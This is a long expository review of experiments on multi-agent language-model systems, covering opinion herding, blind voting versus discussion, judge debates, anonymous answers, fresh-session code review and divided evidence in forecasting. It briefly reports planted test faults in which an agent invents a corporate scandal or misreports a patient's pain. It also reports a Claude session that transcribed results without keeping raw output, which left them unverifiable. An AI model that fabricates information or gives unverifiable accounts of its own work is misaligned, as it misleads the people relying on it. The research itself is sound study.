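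The ring network preserved the most variance in opinions, but this doesn't establish that sparse networks keep opinions varied. The networks differed in several ways at once, and the ring's advantage over the full network was no longer statistically clear when Fadel and colleagues used the agents' own stated opinions.

### Three remedies in the prompt

Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways to preserve the spread of opinion while agents kept reading one another's replies. In the first, Private Anchor, each agent wrote a reply that no other agent saw, then a public one. The prompt for the public reply specified how much weight the agent should give its own view.

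The second, Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate, removed names and near-duplicate arguments, and brought back earlier arguments for a side that had almost disappeared. Each agent answered twice, once with each side's arguments first. Its opinion changed only if both answers moved in the same direction, and then only by the smaller move. Agents whose opinion had not changed for two rounds also had to respond to an argument for the opposite side.

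In the third remedy, Role-Grounding Reasoning, each agent wrote a sentence about its persona's everyday concerns and then reasoned from it. The prompt also stated that agreement by others did not count as a reason.

| Remedy | Variance at round 10 | Average round at which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 3.9 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 2.9 |
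| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 0.226 | 4.0 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 3.6 |

Most of the remedies delayed the loss of variance by about a round, but in most runs the variance still halved by round 10. The average halving times exclude runs in which it never halved. None of the remedies kept as much variance as the agents had when they worked alone (0.324).

Private replies lost variety about as early as replies in ordinary groups, so a secret ballot after a discussion is unlikely to recover the opinions agents would have formed alone.

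Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate preserved the most variance, but its rule for accepting changes makes it harder for agents to change their opinions, whether or not the arguments are good. Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of the arguments, so they can't tell whether agents considered more views or just became less responsive. The model that scored opinions also helped run this remedy and Private Anchor, which may have made both look more effective. The study used small models and only four topics, so its results are better evidence that variance falls than of how much a larger model would lose.

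### Songs with visible counts

Agents don't need to exchange arguments to influence one another. In the Music Lab experiments of 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They divided participants into separate "worlds" that all started with no downloads. Each of the two experiments had eight worlds where people saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and one where they saw no counts.

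Visible download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. A song that happened to get a few early downloads in one world could become a hit there and do poorly in another. The effect was stronger when the website listed songs by popularity. Popularity among people who saw no counts serves as a baseline, though it measures what people choose on their own, not whether a song is good.

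Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. They used the lyrics of 48 newly generated songs, so the models could not have learned how popular the songs were in training. For each model, they ran one world of 1,440 agents without counts, eight worlds of 720 agents with counts, and eight more that also listed the songs by popularity. The agents had different ages, countries and favourite kinds of music.

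Each agent saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of those songs to recommend. Every recommendation added one to the count the next agent saw. An agent could recommend only songs it had chosen, so choosing popular titles gave those songs another chance to gain recommendations.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the results moved from independent choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *pᵢ* is a song's share of recommendations when agents see counts and *qᵢ* is its share when they don't, the divergence is

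Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. If two songs each get half of the recommendations without counts but get 90% and 10% with them, the divergence is 0.37.

Counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of people when songs were in random order and four times when they were in order of popularity. In the worlds ordered by popularity, the later shares had a correlation of 0.998 with the choices of the first 30 Gemma 3 4B agents, but only 0.118 with that model's independent choices. For people in the ordered worlds, these correlations were 0.723 and 0.557.

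Human groups also recovered from early accidents more reliably. Hashemi and colleagues split the choices in each world into an earlier and a later half, and correlated each half with the ranking from the world without counts. When songs were listed by popularity, the correlation for people rose from 0.575 in the earlier half to 0.660 in the later half. It rose in 15 of the 16 human worlds across both experiments. For the models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero when songs were listed by popularity. A longer run might still have corrected the models' rankings.

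More capable models followed the counts less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between divergence and a general capability score was −0.85 with songs in order of popularity and −0.55 with songs in random order, although the second could be due to chance. When songs were in order of popularity, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did. Models that developers classify as reasoning models also followed the counts less, except for GPT-5 nano. These comparisons don't show that capability itself makes models follow the counts less. The stronger models also did not consistently correct early accidents.

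The comparison with people is only approximate. People listened to music and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. The agents chose from titles alone, so the counts may have been the most useful information they had at that point. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent choose twelve songs, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

When Hashemi and colleagues randomly split each model's independent agents into two groups of 720, both groups produced nearly the same ranking. Repeating a blind poll of one model should therefore give a similar result, which is a clear benefit of separation. The result of a poll with visible counts may instead depend on which agents answered first. But a repeatable result can still reflect the model's biases. Even when they saw no counts, the models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people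 did.

### Three kinds of question about one code change

A code change can raise questions with checkable answers, such as whether the Wasmtime function uses the wrong table, as well as forecasts and matters of value. For checkable questions, a plain vote is a strong choice if the reviewers' mistakes differ, as they did in arithmetic, but discussion is more promising if the reviewers disagree and can test each step, as in the logic puzzles. A fair trial would give both methods the same number of responses and include a control group of reviewers who check their work alone, since the extra responses might help them just as much.

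Estimating how likely an attacker is to exploit the flaw within a year is a forecasting task. The Metaculus experiment gives some support for letting different models revise their forecasts once after they commit, but none for having copies of one model do so. The project can keep the forecasts from before and after revision and score both as the outcomes become known, so it needn't decide in advance which to trust.

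The choice between a faster function and a more readable one depends partly on taste and values, so greater agreement among the agents can't be treated as greater accuracy. The maintainer may also want to know how much opinions differ. The agents' first, separate answers show this better than a vote taken after several rounds of reading each other's answers. Discussion could still raise a consideration nobody had thought of, such as who will maintain the function later.

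## Tests of blind verdicts and early aggregation

Comparisons between voting and discussion usually change several things at once, such as how many responses the agents write and how they reach a final answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues avoided this by running four versions of POIROT, the protocol in which agents work out what caused a failure in their own system. The versions differ only in what each agent has seen when it votes.

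### Finding the faulty component

A separate model first lists every component in which the failure could have started, including agents, software, hardware and people. Each agent then votes in private by marking every component it blames, if any. The system returns the component with the most marks, or several components if there were several faults. The answer counts as correct only if it matches the true cause exactly. The original rule gave slightly more weight to agents that blamed themselves, but a plain count would have returned the same answer in every case.

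The four versions give the agents progressively more contact:

- **Log only:** each agent votes after rereading its own part of the session log.
- **Own assessment:** it first writes a report on its own and its peers' behaviour, including any suspects.
- **All assessments:** it also reads a summary of every agent's report before it votes.
- **Questioning:** it reads the summary and questions its peers before it votes.

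Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks. They took 121 failures from Who&When that arose naturally in systems of two to four agents. RehabTeam uses three agents to simulate a clinic that plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children. The experimenters planted one or more faults in each of 150 runs, such as a doctor who misreports a patient's pain. TradingAgents uses twelve agents to simulate an investment firm. In each of 102 runs, one agent misbehaved, for example by inventing a corporate scandal.

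| Failures attributed correctly | Log only | Own assessment | All assessments | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TradingAgents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.3% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 66.7% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 37.3% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.0% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 40.7% | 46.7% | 44.7% | 29.3% |
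| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 29.3% | 30.7% | 32.0% | 18.7% |
| Who&When, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 52.1% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 50.4% | 49.6% | 46.3% | 50.4% |

On TradingAgents, reading the other assessments before voting lowered scores by 49.0 percentage points for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B, and by 12.7 for GPT-OSS 20B. The experimenters reran only the vote, using the same saved sessions and assessments, so the difference must come from the reading. Reading the assessments also made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, raising their share from 0–39% of cases to 30–79%.

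Writing their own assessments before reading the others' did not stop agents from changing their minds. On TradingAgents, 60% to 92% of the votes changed. The secret ballot did not preserve the agents' original judgements either, much as private replies did little to preserve opinions in the experiment by Fadel and colleagues. Secrecy only helps an agent that still disagrees but won't say so. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) asks each agent for a private and a public answer in every round, which helps distinguish these agents from those that have really changed their minds.

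Questioning peers broke up the unanimity in eight of the nine combinations but did not restore accuracy. On TradingAgents, accuracy stayed 17 to 35 points below that of votes cast after the agents' own assessments. On RehabTeam, questioning lowered accuracy by a further 13 to 16 points, because it led agents to accuse components that were not faulty. On TradingAgents, the full protocol also used four to six times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as the version with only the agents' own assessments.

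Independence alone doesn't explain why that version did best, since the votes from the log were independent too. When GPT-OSS 20B voted from the log on TradingAgents, it marked an average of 7.6 of the 15 components. When it wrote its own assessment first, it marked an average of only 0.5 and left more than half of its ballots blank. The remaining votes were almost always right, and the group's accuracy rose from 37% to 67%. Blind votes therefore seem to work better when agents first do some careful work alone and can abstain.

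In all nine combinations, votes cast after the agents' own assessments also beat a single outside model that read the whole log. This comparison is less controlled, because the voting system used several times as many tokens and was given the number of faulty components to return, which the outside model had to determine.

### A conspicuous but harmless anomaly

In the TradingAgents sessions, a data feed reports company results from quarters after the simulated date. The experimenters did not plant this oddity and it did not cause the failures, but most of the assessments mention it. Agents that had read only their own assessment usually blamed the real culprit. The shared summary showed them that many of their peers suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that reports company results, and ended with a list of components that several agents had flagged. Many agents then added the Fundamentals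 Analyst to their vote while still blaming the culprit.

Suppose five of the twelve agents blame the culprit and the other seven leave their ballots blank, so the culprit wins with five votes. After reading the summary, eleven agents mark the culprit and all twelve mark the Fundamentals Analyst. The system then wrongly returns the Fundamentals Analyst, even though more agents name the culprit than before.

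The votes of GPT-OSS 120B changed in a similar way. After the model read the summary, 48% of its votes on TradingAgents added the culprit and only 1% dropped it, but 82% added an innocent component. The summary spread correct information, but the extra suspects outweighed it. In the cascade model, agents give up their own evidence, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that agents here could conform without giving up their own judgement.

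The data feed may be only part of the explanation. It fits the results for DeepSeek, whose agents named the Fundamentals Analyst in almost every run where neither that agent nor the Market Analyst was at fault. But GPT-OSS 120B usually named the Market Analyst. Two analysts in the sessions also report figures without calling the tools that would retrieve them, another unplanned oddity that may have drawn suspicion to the Market Analyst.

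Some of the loss may also come from how the system counts votes. After reading the summary, all twelve DeepSeek agents cast identical votes in 55% of the TradingAgents cases, and across all cases they voted for two components on average. If all twelve mark the same two components, the two tie, but the system has to return one. The published rule does not specify a tie-break. The results would fit one that favours components near the top of the list, where the Market Analyst comes first and the Fundamentals Analyst second, because DeepSeek still found every fault in those two agents and almost none further down. A random tie-break would have given the right answer in about half of any tied cases, and a maintainer who saw both names with equal support would at least have known which two components to check.

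### What carries over to other systems

A loss of this size occurred only on TradingAgents. Across the six combinations on the other two benchmarks, sharing assessments lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, and none of the individual changes was statistically significant. Who&When has short logs, and no step of the protocol had a significant effect there. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also note that neither of these benchmarks has a component that attracts attention as the Fundamentals Analyst did.

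The loss of independence is more general, since unanimity rose on every benchmark. With GPT-OSS 120B on Who&When, the share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20% to 36% when agents read one another's assessments. The share of unanimous cases tripled, but the group's accuracy barely changed. Similarly, looking at other forecasts helped each of the earnings forecasters on Estimize but not their consensus.

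A yes-or-no vote on the Wasmtime change would rule out the mechanism seen on TradingAgents, because a reviewer can't add a second answer to its first. But in many reviews, the reviewers list problems instead. If five reviewers each list the functions they suspect, and all notice an untidy but harmless function near the flawed one, the harmless function could get more votes than the flawed one after they read each other's lists.

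Dellibarda Varela and colleagues propose several ways to prevent this but have not yet tested them. Agents could name a single root cause or explicitly abstain, the summary could omit the list of commonly flagged components, or the system could divide each vote by the number of components it names. The voting prompt already included an instruction to focus on the root cause, so limiting each ballot to one component looks more promising than adding another instruction. If the system counts the votes before the agents read the summary, it needs none of these changes and can still share the assessments afterwards.

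### Hiding scores but showing reasons

If seeing other agents' verdicts is the problem, a designer might hide the verdicts and share only the reasons. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with model judges that scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5. In the main procedure, a strict judge and a lenient judge, both using the same model, scored each text separately. They then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores over four rounds, and the system averaged the final scores. In another version, the judges saw only each other's reasons.

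The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from human scores, averaged over six models.

| Judges | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges, scores visible | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores visible | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.994 |

Hiding the scores made the results worse and left the judges further apart, with an average final gap of 0.385 points on essays instead of 0.176. Song and colleagues conclude that visible scores help judges calibrate to each other. A judge that reads a list of complaints without a score can't tell whether the other judge considered them minor or serious. Kaesberg and colleagues had found something similar when they shared agents' reasoning but hid their solutions. Hiding part of a message is therefore a poor substitute for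 a blind vote, because the judge still reads the other's case before giving its final score.

Most of the error came from the strict role, and averaging the scores before discussion would have reduced it. On essays, the strict judge working alone scored 0.75 points below the human average, and the lenient judge scored 0.09 points above it. The average of these separate scores would have been 0.33 points too low. After discussion it was 0.59 points too low, so the strict judge pulled the lenient one down more than the lenient one pulled the strict one up. With GPT-4o mini, the pair's average essay score fell from 3.08 before discussion to 2.45 at the end, compared with a human average of 3.49.

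A better remedy is not to assign the strict role, since one neutral judge did better on average than any pair. With Qwen3.5-27B, however, two neutral judges who discussed their scores were closer to the human scores on both tasks than one judge was.

### Debating judges and a judge of judgements

Separate verdicts can also be combined by another model instead of by a count or an average. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with debate on a task where judges choose the better of two responses. In the debates, a judge gave its verdict, a critic replied, and the judge could revise over three rounds. In the other method, two to four models judged separately, and a meta-judge then read their verdicts and either chose one or wrote its own.

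The researchers looked for bias by changing the prompt in ways that should not affect the verdict. They swapped the order of the responses, lengthened one of them, or stated that most people preferred one. They also asked judges to work through the task first, although that could legitimately improve a verdict. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

Debate lowered consistency after one round in all 72 comparisons, which covered nine pairings of judge and critic, four prompt changes and two datasets. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, its consistency under swapped order fell from 82.1% to 71.5% on one dataset, and two more rounds barely changed it. Meta-judges' consistency usually stayed within about two points of a single judge's. GPT-4o mini's consistency under swapped order rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the other dataset when it could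 draw on four models' verdicts.

These results support separate verdicts, but less strongly than they first appear to. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, so the critic opposed even sound verdicts. The measure also can't distinguish stronger bias from more random verdicts, and a judge whose verdicts are consistent may still be wrong.

The judge's consistency also depends heavily on the critic. In another test, Ma and colleagues modified a critic so that the order of the responses could not affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o mini's consistency under swapped order was 83.1%, compared with 64.8% after debating a copy of itself. But such a critic tends to raise the same objections in either order, which makes the judge more consistent whether or not the objections are right.

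### Hiding who wrote an answer

A milder protection lets agents read one another's answers but not see who wrote them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this by extending their urn model of debate. An agent now adds *w*(own) balls for its own previous answer and *w*(peer) balls for a peer's. If the two answers differ, the agent's probability of adopting the peer's answer minus its probability of keeping its own is

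(α(peer) − α(own) + *w*(peer) − *w*(own))/total

where α is the number of balls already in the urn for each answer and the total includes the new ones. Suppose an agent starts with five balls for each answer, then adds three for the peer's and one for its own. It adopts the peer's answer 8 times in 14 and keeps its own 6 times in 14. Without labels, it can't tell which answer is its own, so it has to weight them equally and the gap disappears.

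In the experiments, five copies of a model debated, and each read its own previous answer and one peer's. Labelling the answers made agents favour the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B agents that disagreed on medical questions adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept their own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%.

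The model predicts an even split for identical agents, so an even split doesn't show that they chose the better answer. But for the same model and questions, removing labels cut the rate of switches from right to wrong by 64.3% and from wrong to right by only 14.9%. Identical agents have equally many chances to make either switch, so accuracy should improve unless corrections were more than 4.3 times as common as harmful switches with labels. This is a better trade-off than Hussain and Nielbo got from prompts that told models to resist their peers.

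The direction of the bias is less certain. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that text became more persuasive when the prompt labelled it as the reader's own, whereas Choi and colleagues mostly found a preference for peers. Removing the labels avoids both effects, so a designer doesn't need to know which will be stronger. The protection is only partial, because the agents still adopted the peer's answer about half the time, and Hu and Qu found that an asserted answer keeps most of its influence even when it isn't attributed to a speaker.

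Models that grade one another can also combine anonymity with blind commitment. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a judge commits to its score in a public record before the model that wrote the answer reveals its identity. The score stays secret until then, and anyone can later check that the judge did not change it. The proposal follows a pilot with only a few questions, so it shows how to make blind grading verifiable but does not show that blind grading produces better grades.

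### Debating only when the first answer is uncertain

A blind first answer can also determine whether any discussion takes place. Yoa and colleagues base this decision on one leading agent's confidence in its own answer. The leader answers alone, and the system checks the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its final answer. If any token's probability was too low, or the model spread its probability too widely over the alternatives, the system asks another agent to challenge the answer. The leader then revises. If it is still uncertain, it hears from a supporting agent and possibly an expert. The discussion stops as soon as the leader's confidence is high enough.

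| Method (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 500 mathematics problems) | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Leader that consults others when uncertain | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The method beat the vote by four problems out of 500, and by two with GPT-4.1 mini. Its saving is much clearer, as it used about a fifth of the vote's tokens. The comparison does not include a leader that always consults the same agents, so it can't show whether skipping some discussions improves accuracy or only saves tokens.

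Such a gate lets confident mistakes through. In a combined test of both models, answers in which every token had a probability of at least 99% were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when the lowest token probability was under 50%. The signal is useful, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and no other agent would have checked them. The agents that the leader does consult have read its answer first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

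A project could instead hold a blind vote first, and have its five code reviewers discuss a change only if they disagree. Among independent reviewers, narrow votes are much less reliable than unanimous ones, so discussion would go to the changes that most need it. But five independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time would all agree on only 17% of changes, so the vote would avoid little discussion. If each were right 90% of the time, they would all agree on 59%.

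Shared errors would make unanimous votes more common and less reliable. A gate that accepted every unanimous verdict would have passed all 29 wrong verdicts on which Kohli's nine judges agreed. Debating them might not have helped much either, since no judge had the right answer to defend. For unanimous verdicts, a project would do better to use some of what it saves to gather evidence from outside the group, such as by testing a random sample of the changes that all five reviewers called safe.

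## Tests of separate contexts and divided evidence

A blind vote hides other agents' verdicts, but a reviewer can also be swayed by the material used to produce the work it reviews. This often happens when a developer asks a single model to write some code and then to check it in the same conversation. The context still holds the instructions, the model's earlier reasoning and every compromise it made. Opening a new session removes this material.

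### Reviewing in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a new session leads to better reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. One of them made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed every piece under four conditions, in three separate runs.

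Each review received an F1 score, which is high only if both precision and recall are high. Precision is the share of a review's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). A review that lists eight problems and finds two of the five planted errors has a precision of 25%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 31%. Real flaws that nobody planted counted as false alarms, which lowered all the scores.

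| What the reviewer could read | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |
| New session: the original request and the work | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| New session: only the work | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

A review in a new session scored higher than a second review in the old one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004). But the new-session review led a single review in the old session by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). The first version of the paper made a stronger claim. It tested only the first run, where the new session did best, and stated that the ranking held in all three runs. The revised version withdraws that claim.

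Each new session contains only one review, so the most direct test compares it with a single review in the old session. That test shows no reliable benefit. The evidence is clearer that reviewing again in the same conversation doesn't help, so a developer who wants another review should open a new session for it.

Song also reports that a Claude session transcribed the reviews into result files and kept no raw output. For the third run of single same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions of errors appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded this run because he can't confirm that these descriptions are unedited model output. The run scored only 19.4%, and including it would have made the new session's lead over all three alternatives significant. Without raw output, nobody can verify the other runs either.

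Language also complicates the comparison, because the model mostly wrote its new-session reviews in English and its same-session reviews in Korean. The model may reason better in English, which could favour the new sessions, but the scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions and may have missed correct findings in English.

Song also had new sessions review a draft of the paper. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables, and a later one found 10 errors in the references. The problem with the records emerged only when Song returned to the files for another study. A reviewer that receives only the finished text can't check the records behind it.

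### Adding a reviewer from another developer

A new session changes what the reviewer reads but still uses the same model. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of about 32%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 27% to 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24% to 27%, depending on whether they saw the original request. None of these scores differed significantly from Claude's 28.6% in a new session.

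The models found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of these errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews in separate new sessions together found only 64, or 42.7%. The second Claude review found eight errors that the first had missed, while the GPT-5.4 review found 29.

However, GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces for which two GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, those reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. To separate the two effects, Song suggests an experiment that independently varies which model writes the work, which model reviews it and what the reviewer can read.

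One result does favour a different model. On the tutorials, all three outside models scored higher than Claude. Greater capability doesn't easily explain this, because the three included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the lowest score overall. Song did not test the difference for significance.

The headline figures also come from Claude's best run, in which it found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

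Even the models in the mixed pair missed many of the same errors. Both missed 65 of the 150, compared with about 54 expected if they had found errors independently. This fits the correlated errors that researchers have measured between other models that never communicate.

Song also measured overlap, the number of errors that two reviews both found divided by the number that either found. Overlap averaged 52% for two Claude reviews in new sessions and was 60% for a Claude review in the old session and one in a new session, so there was no sign that changing the context changed which errors Claude found. It averaged 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The measure is rough because overlap also depends on how many errors each review finds.

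Song also cannot be sure that GPT-5.4's context was fully separate. The model ran inside a coding tool that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of the model's findings mention the answer files. Still, anyone who relies on separate contexts needs a log of which files each agent could open.

### Giving agents different evidence

Designers can also try to make agents' errors less alike by giving each agent different evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes InfoDelphi, a forecasting system that does this. For each yes-or-no question, the system starts with up to 20 documents and ranks them by how well their words match the question. All three agents receive the top half, called the public pool, and each remaining document goes to only one agent.

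Each agent writes down a probability, its reasons and citations for the documents it relied on. The system passes the reasons and cited documents to the other agents, but never the probabilities, yes-or-no predictions or group average. The agents then forecast again, and the system averages the new forecasts. The human Delphi method, by contrast, usually sends the median back to everyone.

Li, Tao and colleagues justify the design with a proposition about error correlation. They assume that an agent's error is *w* times an error from the public documents plus (1 − *w*) times an error from its private ones, where *w* is the share of documents that are public. If the private errors are unrelated to one another and to the public error, the correlation between two agents' errors is

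ρ = *w*²σ²(public)/(*w*²σ²(public) + (1 − *w*)²σ²(private))

With *w* = 0.5 and equal variances, ρ is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. By the earlier formula, three agents are then equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. If all the documents are public, ρ is 1 and three agents are equivalent to only one.

But a lower correlation does not guarantee a better forecast. Li, Tao and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which every document adds an independent error and each agent averages the documents it reads. Suppose there are twelve documents. Three agents all read the same six public documents, and each also reads two that the others don't see, so each reads eight and ρ is 0.75. The variance of the group's average is 17% lower than if all three had read the same eight documents, but 25% higher than if all three had read all twelve. In this model, dividing the evidence helps only if agents can't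 read everything. If it also helps agents that can read everything, the reason must be how language models use documents or influence one another. For example, they might all fix on the same misleading article.

### Which part of InfoDelphi helped

Li, Tao and colleagues tested InfoDelphi with GPT-5.4 mini on 250 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. Since 23.2% of the questions resolved as yes, forecasting 23.2% for every question would score 0.1782.

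| What agents read and exchanged | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided evidence; reasons and cited documents exchanged | 0.1647 |
| Divided evidence; only probabilities exchanged | 0.1687 |
| Divided evidence; no exchange | 0.1698 |
| Everyone reads everything; reasons and probabilities exchanged | 0.1815 |
| Everyone reads everything; reasons exchanged, probabilities hidden | 0.1649 |

These scores come before a final adjustment that pulls forecasts toward 30%, which the researchers tuned on the same questions.

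The version without any exchange, a blind average, scored almost as well as the full system, and the difference was not significant. Agents with different evidence therefore needed little discussion to do well here. When every agent read all the evidence and saw the other agents' probabilities, the score was significantly worse, and also worse than always forecasting 23.2%.

In the last row, where everyone read everything, hiding the probabilities alone improved the score from 0.1815 to 0.1649, almost exactly the score of the full system. This complicates Li, Tao and colleagues' conclusion that dividing the evidence accounts for most of the gain. On 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX, hiding the probabilities made hardly any difference (0.2426 instead of 0.2433), while the full system scored 0.2212. These results support both measures, but which one matters more depends on the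 questions.

Hiding probabilities helped the forecasters on Polymarket, whereas hiding scores had made the essay judges less accurate. This may be because the forecasters also received the documents behind each argument and could judge its strength for themselves, but nobody has tested this explanation.

When the agents all read the same documents, one exchange removed about three-quarters of their disagreement and left their errors almost perfectly correlated. Agents with divided evidence converged much less. Even with random sampling turned off, they kept 72% of their usual initial disagreement, so the different documents caused most of it. Scores were statistically indistinguishable whether the public pool held 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents.

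### When separate reports are enough

Every InfoDelphi agent gets the most relevant documents, so each can make a reasonable forecast alone. A blind vote may be useless if each agent has only one part of the evidence needed to reach an answer, as with the three clues about the Wasmtime change. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) work out when separate reports preserve everything the group knows.

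In one of their tasks, three agents estimate whether a machine is faulty. They share an inspection report, and each also has a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time. Once the machine's true state is fixed, the readings are independent. A coordinator can then combine the agents' probabilities without loss by multiplying their odds and dividing out the extra copies of the shared evidence:

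combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃)/(shared odds)²

Suppose the inspection alone puts the chance of a fault at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent reports about 90%, or 9.33 to 1. The combined odds are 9.33³/4², or about 51 to 1, a probability of 98%. A plain average would stay at 90%. When Chu and Shen used the odds formula to combine reports from two Qwen models, they got the exact answer for all 32 patterns of evidence. In such cases, agents can commit to their probabilities blind without any loss of accuracy.

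In another task, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If there are two equally common types, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it saw, so no formula can recover the answer from their reports. On 60 orders with several specifications to compare, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44, while forwarding the specifications to one model gave the right answer for all 60.

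An agent may also not know which of its facts matter. In a third task, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and another needed one of them. When the holder had to send what it could in a short message, the answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent first asked for the entry it needed, the answer was right in all 100. A more compact format for the table worked as well as asking, so conversation is useful here mainly when sending everything is impractical.

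### Language models and hidden profiles

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted hidden profiles from psychology into HiddenBench, a 65-task test for language models.

In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate a village. All of them know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that both are ready to receive people. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent has one further fact:

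- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road. But an agent that knows only one of these facts has little reason to choose it.

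Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 8% to 22% of the time before discussion. After discussion the average was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1%, while GPT-5 nano did not improve. *Silo-Bench (2026)* found a similar gap on distributed computing tasks, where agents organised their communication sensibly but failed to reach correct joint answers.

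Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report group votes on HiddenBench for 12 models. On average, a blind vote was right on about 9% of tasks, a vote after discussion on a little over 25%, and a vote by agents with all the facts on about 70%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 7.7%, 43.1% and 95.4%.

Most tasks have three options, so a blind vote does much worse than a random choice. It can also be right less often than individual voters are. Before discussion, 15.8% of the individual DeepSeek-V4-Pro votes were right, about twice the share of correct group decisions. The shared facts lead most agents to the same wrong answer, and these agents outvote the few that choose differently.

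HiddenBench can't show how often this happens in practice, because its creators selected tasks on which separate agents fail. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the 65 tasks. Li, Naito and Shirado kept a task only if agents with partial evidence were right at most 20% of the time and agents with all the evidence were right at least 80% of the time. A blind vote was bound to do badly on these tasks, so the small benefit from discussion is the more informative finding.

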